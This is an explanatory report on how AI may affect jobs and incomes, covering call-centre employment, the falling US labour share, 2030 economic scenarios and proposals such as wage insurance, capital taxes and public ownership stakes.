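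The closest evidence concerns people who finish their education during a recession. Manning and Aguirre cite studies by Kahn (2010) and by Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012), which found that these people can earn less for years afterwards. Manning and Aguirre add that even a small early loss can build up over a career, so comparing workers at a single moment may understate what young people lose.

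Suppose a 23-year-old would normally earn $50,000 a year but starts 10% below that. If the gap closes by one percentage point a year, they would lose $27,500 over ten years. If it never closes, they would lose $200,000 over a 40-year career. A 60-year-old who loses a $50,000 job, finds another at 18% less and retires at 65 would lose $45,000. In these examples, which ignore pay rises and interest, whether a young person catches up matters more than how far behind they start.

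After a recession, firms start hiring again, so people who began in a poor job can move to a better one. If AI permanently removes junior posts, fewer of those better jobs will be open to people without experience. But a 23-year-old has less training and experience in one occupation to lose than a 50-year-old, and can switch to nursing or electrical work with most of a career still ahead. Research on recessions cannot show which effect will be larger.

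### What retraining achieves

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares people who took training between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who used the same services but got only job-search help. The training was funded by the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main American public programme for jobseekers. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were among the most common AI-exposed trainees, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025).

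For people from highly exposed jobs, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. The gain for people from less exposed jobs was high throughout. Most of the increase came from exposed workers moving into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part from courses that teach skills for working with AI.

In the first version of the study, from August 2025, Hyman and colleagues found that exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive jobs gained 29% less than those who took more general training. But they also estimated that in 25 to 40% of occupations, workers earned more by moving into more AI-intensive jobs. An office clerk may therefore do better to learn something AI does badly than to follow the usual advice to "learn AI", though that advice suits some occupations.

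A gain of $3,000 a quarter, or $12,000 a year, is large for this group, but trainees may still earn less than they did in their old jobs. Suppose an office clerk earning $45,000 a year loses her job, and would find work at $30,000 without training or $42,000 with it. Training raises her pay by $12,000, but she still earns $3,000 less than before.

Future gains from training may also be smaller than measured. In the first version of the study, the positive results came from the most recent years, when employers were shortest of workers, and hiring has since slowed. People who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who don't, which would make training look better than it is. As with the skilled trades, moving into less exposed work helps less if many others do the same.

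### Call centres around the world

Call-centre work is an early test of AI's effect on jobs outside the United States, because chatbots do much the same task and the industry employs many people in poorer countries. Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Employment has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-over-year decline. The decline began in high-income countries.

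Revelio Labs also compared call centres with other office and administrative work in middle-income countries. The two grew together until ChatGPT came out. Call centre jobs then stalled or shrank, while the other jobs kept growing. That pattern fits displacement by AI, and the chief executive of the outsourcing company TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25 to 50%. But the comparison does not rule out other causes specific to call centres, such as clients moving work back to their own countries.

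Among call-centre workers in middle-income countries who change jobs, only 10.8% move into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), software or data, where median pay is 7 to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. According to an ILO working paper cited by Revelio Labs, few jobs in lower-income countries are highly exposed to automation, but these include many of the entry-level office posts through which women and young people have found steady work. When a call-centre job disappears, future applicants can therefore lose a route into office work too.

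Yet the industry is still growing in the Philippines, one of its largest centres. The contact-centre and business-process segment added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and now employs 1.68 million, according to industry association figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Philippine employment can grow while the world total falls if companies in rich countries move work abroad, and AI may encourage them to. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when software lowers language barriers. The Philippine figures also cover work other than answering calls, so they are not directly comparable with Revelio's.

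The economist J.C. Punongbayan explains in The Straits Times that growth doesn't rule out displacement, because firms may be cutting some jobs while adding others, and might have hired more without AI. The industry has lowered its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks this partly corrects an over-ambitious plan, since the old target would have required growth of 9.6% a year and the industry grew by 3.7% in 2025. American proposals to discourage companies from sending call-centre work abroad could also slow hiring, regardless of AI.

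Jamaica's outsourcing sector has fared much worse. It lost a third of its jobs in two years and now employs about 40,000 people, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). Yoni Epstein, head of the industry association, blames low productivity, a shortage of workers and Hurricane Melissa. The hurricane struck in October 2025, so it can't explain earlier losses. Low productivity might explain them, but its effect is hard to separate from AI's, because a client who can hand simple calls to a chatbot has less reason to keep paying a slow call centre.

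## Who should pay: workers, owners or the state

When an employer replaces a call-centre worker with a chatbot, part of the saved wage goes to the AI company that sells the chatbot, and the rest goes to the employer's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices. The worker gets almost none of it unless somebody passes it on.

### The labour share

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and software. Suppose a country earns $100 and its workers get $60. If AI raises income to $130 and the labour share falls from 60% to 50%, workers get $65. If the labour share falls to 50% but income rises only to $110, they get $55.

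Automation lowers workers' share of income because all the money once paid in wages for a task goes to the software's owner, though new tasks for people can raise that share again.

American workers received 53.0% of the output of non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, put the share at 52.8% for the second quarter, but that figure predates a revision of the data. A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the only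 year since 1929 in which it is below half. This measure is lower partly because it leaves out what the self-employed earn from their own work.

AI cannot explain most of the decline in workers' share of national income, because most of it came before ChatGPT. The Bureau's measure was 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57% (Phillips, 2026). AI may have contributed to the latest drop. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.1% and hourly pay after inflation by 1.0%, but other causes, such as employers' bargaining power, could produce the same gap.

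### Three scenarios for 2030

How far the share might fall is the subject of a report from Anthropic's research institute. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, divide American workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62.4% of workers. In the model, AI directly affects only this group, and not electricians, cooks or drivers. The scenarios differ mainly in these assumptions about 2030:

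| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

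In the harsher scenarios, displaced cognitive workers also have more trouble finding a job in the other group. The starting values for 2026 come from data on AI use, but the 2030 values are assumptions.

The substantial scenario shows how these numbers turn into a labour share. For small changes, the model gives:

$$\Delta \ln s_L \approx -(1-\rho)\,\psi A + (1-\sigma)\,\psi A a - (1-\sigma)\frac{s_K}{s_L}\,\Delta \ln r$$

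The labour share $s_L$ starts at 60% and the capital share $s_K$ at 40%. AI does 12% of all work ($A = 0.12$), and 75% of that replaces a person ($\psi = 0.75$). People get $\rho = 0.25$ new tasks for each automated one. The log gain per task is $a = 0.45$, and $\sigma = 0.5$ measures how readily buyers switch to tasks that become cheaper. The cost of using capital rises by $\Delta \ln r = 0.045$ because firms want more data centres and machines.

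The first term, −0.068, is the pay that moves to software after allowing for new tasks. The second is +0.020, because the tasks that still need people become relatively expensive and buyers spend a larger share on them. The third is −0.015, because capital costs more too. Together they lower the labour share by about 6%, from 60% of income to 56.4%. The exact solution is 56.1%.

The full results for 2030 are:

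| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Income of capital owners, compared with no AI | | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment among people from cognitive jobs | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
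| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, output is a third higher than it would be without AI, but workers as a whole earn almost the same, and nearly all the extra income goes to owners. Pay shifts from cognitive workers to everyone else, because demand for manual work rises as the economy grows and few displaced office workers move into it. If more of them crowded into the trades, electricians' pay could fall instead. The result also depends on robots not doing trade work before 2030.

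The unemployment figure depends on how fast pay adjusts. Korinek and colleagues assume that pay for cognitive work closes half the gap each year to the level that would keep everyone employed. If pay adjusted at once, it would fall by 42.2% and only 2.6% of these workers would be unemployed. If it adjusted very slowly, it would end 2.8% higher than without AI, but 24.0% would be unemployed. Average pay depends just as much on the supply of capital. It rises by 9.7% in the extreme scenario but would fall by 9.2% if investors added capital much more slowly.

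Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that today's data cannot rule out any of them. The scenarios barely differ before 2028. They also asked 10,980 American adults the questions behind the model, and the typical answers led to an outcome close to the substantial scenario. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, only 3,259 people answered every question, and about a tenth of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario.

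The model leaves out a great deal that could make things worse for workers:

- Robots that could do manual work are missing.
- So are recessions, including the kind in which Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* imagines laid-off workers spending less and causing further layoffs.
- A displaced worker who finds a job in the other group immediately earns that group's full wage, although displaced workers often earn less for years.

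It also leaves out most of the ways AI could speed up research, so growth could be faster than in the extreme scenario. Some outside economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

Anthropic benefits if investors and customers believe its product will transform the economy, which is a reason to be cautious about a report from its own institute. But the equations are public, and anyone can change the assumptions in an online version of the model.

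### Gains that could compensate losers

Economists often call a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The extreme scenario passes this test easily. The table takes an economy that would earn $100 in 2030 without AI, and the last column shows what would happen if owners paid cognitive workers everything they had lost. Amounts are rounded:

| | Without AI | Extreme scenario | Owners compensate cognitive workers |
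|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive workers | $37 | $26 | $37 |
| Other workers | $23 | $34 | $34 |
| Owners of capital | $40 | $73 | $61 |

Owners would still have 50% more than they would without AI. Many workers are also owners, since they hold shares through their pensions. The payment would be about 9% of GDP, which Korinek and colleagues compare to combined American spending on Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health programmes for older people. They know of no transfer on that scale in response to a new technology. They note that compensation mostly did not happen after Chinese imports displaced American factory workers.

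The gains can also be too small to make compensation easy. Korinek and colleagues tested a variant in which AI spreads as in the substantial scenario, but replaces people in 90% of its uses and creates no new tasks, while the supply of capital is slow. GDP is 7.2% higher, but protecting cognitive workers' income would take 84% of the gain. This is so-so automation on a national scale, and it may be politically harder to handle than the extreme scenario because so little of the gain would be left to share.

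### Arguments over who owes what

The case for leaving the cost with workers is partly that customers already share in the gain, for example through cheaper legal advice. There is also precedent, since governments did not compensate typists when offices bought computers. And it is hard to tell who lost a job to AI, as the disputes over hiring show, so a scheme limited to those workers would exclude many people who deserved help. But cheaper services rarely make up for a lost salary. Barr also said in a Federal Reserve speech that the harm to displaced workers can be large and persistent after the mass adoption of technologies such as electricity.

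The case for charging owners is that they receive most of the gain in the scenarios where compensation matters. Some people would charge AI companies because those companies trained their models on other people's work. That argument is stronger for illustrators and translators than for payroll clerks, but a clerk laid off because of AI needs the money just as much. It therefore supports paying people for the use of their work, but is a poor guide to supporting the unemployed.

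If the state pays out of ordinary taxes, the falling labour share limits its revenue, because most governments tax pay more heavily than capital. Suppose a government takes 30% of pay and 15% of capital income. It collects $24 in the $100 economy without AI and about $29 in the extreme scenario. Compensating cognitive workers in that scenario costs nearly $12, so the extra revenue covers less than half of the cost.

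European governments also rely heavily on taxing work. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) examines how different levels of automation would affect their budgets. In its scenario of a large automation shock confined to the private sector, the labour share across the European Union falls by about 8 to 10 percentage points. For comparison, the worldwide labour share in companies fell by about 5 percentage points between 1975 and 2012.

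A tax on automation would raise money but might also slow automation. That could be useful if the tax mostly stops so-so automation, which is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces. Suppose an hour of a clerk's work costs $40 and software can do it for $38. A 10% tax raises the software's cost to $41.80, so the firm keeps the clerk, and society gives up a saving of only $2. If the software costs $4, the tax raises its cost to $4.40 and the firm still automates.

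Governments would find it hard to tax only the software that replaces people. A tax on computing or on the amount of text a model processes would also fall on a nurse who uses AI to draft notes, or a freelancer who uses it to keep up with rivals. AI companies would probably pass some of the tax on to customers. A country that taxed AI when others did not might lose business to them.

### "We Must Act Now"

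On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for urgent preparation and warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). They said the risks include large-scale job displacement and the opportunities include major gains in living standards. They called for incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

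The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement. Korinek is on leave at Anthropic, and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune. Close to 1,800 people had endorsed the statement by the time Forbes (2026) wrote about it.

The main criticism of the "We Must Act Now" statement was that it proposed no policies. Axios thought the organisers had won such broad agreement by keeping the text short and vague. The economics writer Noah Smith argued in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* that this made signing risky, because if the organisers later published specific policies, people would associate the original signers with those too.

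Economists also disagreed about the risk. A month earlier, The Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about AI's net effect on jobs. Half expected no change, five expected losses and three expected growth (beSpacific, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Daron Acemoglu, who signed the statement and has long doubted that AI will raise productivity much, thought AI would likely displace 10% of jobs within a decade (Guggenheim, *AI's Economic Reckoning*, 2026). His forecast is compatible with no net change, since jobs can disappear in some occupations while as many appear in others.

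### Proposals compared

In June, Anthropic (2026) published proposals for the United States that depend on how high unemployment rises. At about 5%, it proposes mainly preparing, with wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts for citizens. At about 10%, it proposes extending unemployment benefits and would support rules that slow the displacement of workers, provided the rules applied to every firm. If unemployment exceeded historical peaks, it would consider new taxes and lasting income support, but it does not yet recommend any particular tax.

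Unemployment is easy to measure but a poor trigger for this purpose. The rate may hardly move if firms stop hiring beginners, and the labour share has reached a record low while unemployment was near 4%. Anthropic acknowledges this and wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and the labour share as well.

The main proposals differ in who pays, and most have been tested only in other circumstances:

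| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Taxpayers | Displaced workers who take a lower-paid job | Good in one US programme, weaker in Canada and Germany |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Employers and taxpayers | People who have lost a job | Good from the 2008–09 recession and the pandemic |
| Taxes on capital or AI use | Owners, AI companies and their customers | Depends on how governments spend the money | Very little on AI itself |
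| Public ownership stakes | Taxpayers or AI companies | All citizens, or holders of accounts | Some from Alaska's oil fund |
| Notice and reporting rules | Employers | Workers and researchers | Weak compliance |
| Bargaining over AI | Employers | Workers with a union or works council | A few contracts |

### Wage insurance and longer benefits

Wage insurance pays part of the difference between a displaced worker's old and new pay for a limited time. If a clerk who earned $45,000 takes a job at $30,000, insurance covering half the gap pays $7,500 a year. An American programme for older workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade got people back to work sooner, and the government recovered the cost through extra income tax and lower spending on unemployment benefits. Anthropic acknowledges that results from Canada and Germany are less encouraging.

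The scheme works only if there are jobs to take. It gives nothing to a 60-year-old who can't find work or a graduate who has never been hired. Unemployment insurance usually doesn't cover the graduate either, because people usually qualify through past work. Anthropic also proposes monthly payments for new entrants who have searched for a documented period without success. This is one of the few ideas aimed at the group for which the evidence of harm is strongest.

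The evidence for longer unemployment benefits is stronger. In the 2008–09 recession and the pandemic, extending benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending. When benefits run out, spending drops sharply. Anthropic wants extensions to start automatically, because Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency laws. But many states still run their payments on old computer systems that struggled with claims in 2020.

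The least visible cost of Anthropic's plan would fall on tradespeople. Anthropic wants to make licensed occupations easier to enter, because about 24% of American workers hold a licence or certificate and the evidence suggests that licensing raises prices and reduces employment. This would help a paralegal who wants to become an electrician, but partly by weakening a rule that protects electricians' pay.

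### Taxes and ownership

Anthropic lists higher taxes on capital gains, taxes on consumption and levies on AI use as possible ways to fund support for people if unemployment becomes very high. Displaced workers would pay a consumption tax along with owners, so it would compensate them only if they got back more than they paid. The company says it is willing to pay its fair share but names no amount, and public money would fund most of its early proposals.

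Instead of taxing owners every year, the state could own part of the country's capital itself. If a public fund held about a sixth of that capital, its income in the extreme scenario would cover cognitive workers' entire loss. Acquiring the stake is difficult because a government that buys shares at market prices pays for the profits investors already expect, and one that takes them for free is imposing a tax.

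The United States has made a small start with a 2025 tax law, under which the Treasury puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, that grows to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, which would help but would not replace a salary. Anthropic wants to extend the accounts to workers exposed to AI and eventually to all working-age adults, partly with shares in AI companies. It acknowledges that the accounts grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon.

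The case for ownership becomes much stronger if AI could eventually do nearly all work. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* concludes that full automation would raise growth dramatically and lower the labour share, while wages could rise or fall. In the most extreme scenario in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), the human part of the economy gradually shrinks towards nothing. If some essential tasks still need people, those people are well paid and inequality eventually falls back. Insurance based on past wages suits an economy that still needs people for those tasks, but makes little sense in the extreme scenario.

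### Jobs or cash

Gene Sperling, who directed the White House's National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, would put full employment ahead of cash payments. In his 2020 book *Economic Dignity*, he argues that an economy should let people care for their families, pursue a purpose and work without humiliation. A monthly payment can help people care for their families, but it does not give them a role. Full employment also raises pay for people who already have jobs, because employers have to compete for them.

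There is only modest support for the common worry that people will stop working if they are given cash. In an American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982 without a fall in overall employment, though more people work part-time. These payments were small or temporary, so they don't show what people would do if most of their income came without work.

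Sperling's approach is hardest to carry out if firms no longer need many office workers, which is the outcome people fear most, because the government would then have to create jobs or pay for them. Care for children and older people is the obvious candidate, since it is short of staff and AI cannot do most of it. Anthropic also supports more public spending on such work. But pay in care is low, and unless governments raise it, a displaced accountant who took a care job would have a purpose but a much lower income. Retraining has the same limit when the jobs it leads to pay much less.

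### Notice, reporting and bargaining

Few laws so far directly address AI and job loss, and most of them concern disclosure. American employers with at least 100 workers must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Since March 2025, New York State has also asked employers giving notice whether automation or AI was a cause, but in the first months none said yes. Automation and AI may not have caused any of those layoffs, or employers may have seen no advantage in admitting that they did.

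In November 2025 the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on their workforce every quarter, including positions left unfilled because of AI, which layoff notices do not cover. If Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it lapses and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it. Anthropic also supports reporting requirements for AI companies and the firms that use their products.

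Bargaining can get money for displaced workers, which reporting rules do not. After a strike in 2023, American film and television writers won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI or treating AI output as source material, which could have lowered writers' fees. In Germany, employers must inform works councils, which are elected to represent staff, when they plan to introduce AI. Since 2021 the councils have also had a right to outside experts to help them assess it.

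Collective bargaining lets workers accept some automation in exchange for better pay, training or slower change. Workers also know better than a legislature which tasks matter to them. But only about a tenth of American employees belong to a union, and a union has little power over a firm that has stopped hiring. Freelancers, whose work AI affected early, usually cannot bargain collectively because American competition law can treat an agreement on rates among independent contractors as price-fixing.
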